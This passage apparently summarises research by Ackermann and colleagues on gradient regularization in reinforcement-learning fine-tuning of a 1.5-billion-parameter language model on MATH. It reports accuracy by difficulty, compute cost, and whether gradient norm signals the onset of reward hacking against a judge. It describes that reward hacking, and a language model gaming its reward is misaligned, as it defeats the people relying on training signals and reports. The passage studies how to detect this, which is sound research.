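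Regularization improved results even when a program checked the answers. On the harder MATH dataset, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy started at 46.3% and reached 54.8% without regularization and 57.6% with it. Between steps 250 and 1,000, the unregularized policy improved on the easiest fifth of the problems, from 87.0% to 87.9%, and got worse on the other four. Ackermann and colleagues interpret this as the policy focusing on easy problems. However, the largest drop, from 76.2% to 73.9%, was on the second-easiest fifth, so overfitting or a loss of coverage could also be responsible.

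The extra gradient adds little time because generating responses takes most of each step. In the MATH runs, generation took 7.4 seconds per step, while the update took 0.15 seconds with gradient regularization and 0.06 seconds without it.

In the unregularized run with the judge, the gradient norm rose as reward hacking began, so it might serve as a warning sign that needs no labels. But the norm also spiked after every reference reset, when nothing had gone wrong, so a rise alone does not show that hacking has begun. The norm could also stay low during hacking if the policy settled on one of the flat but wrong optima that Ackermann and colleagues warn about.
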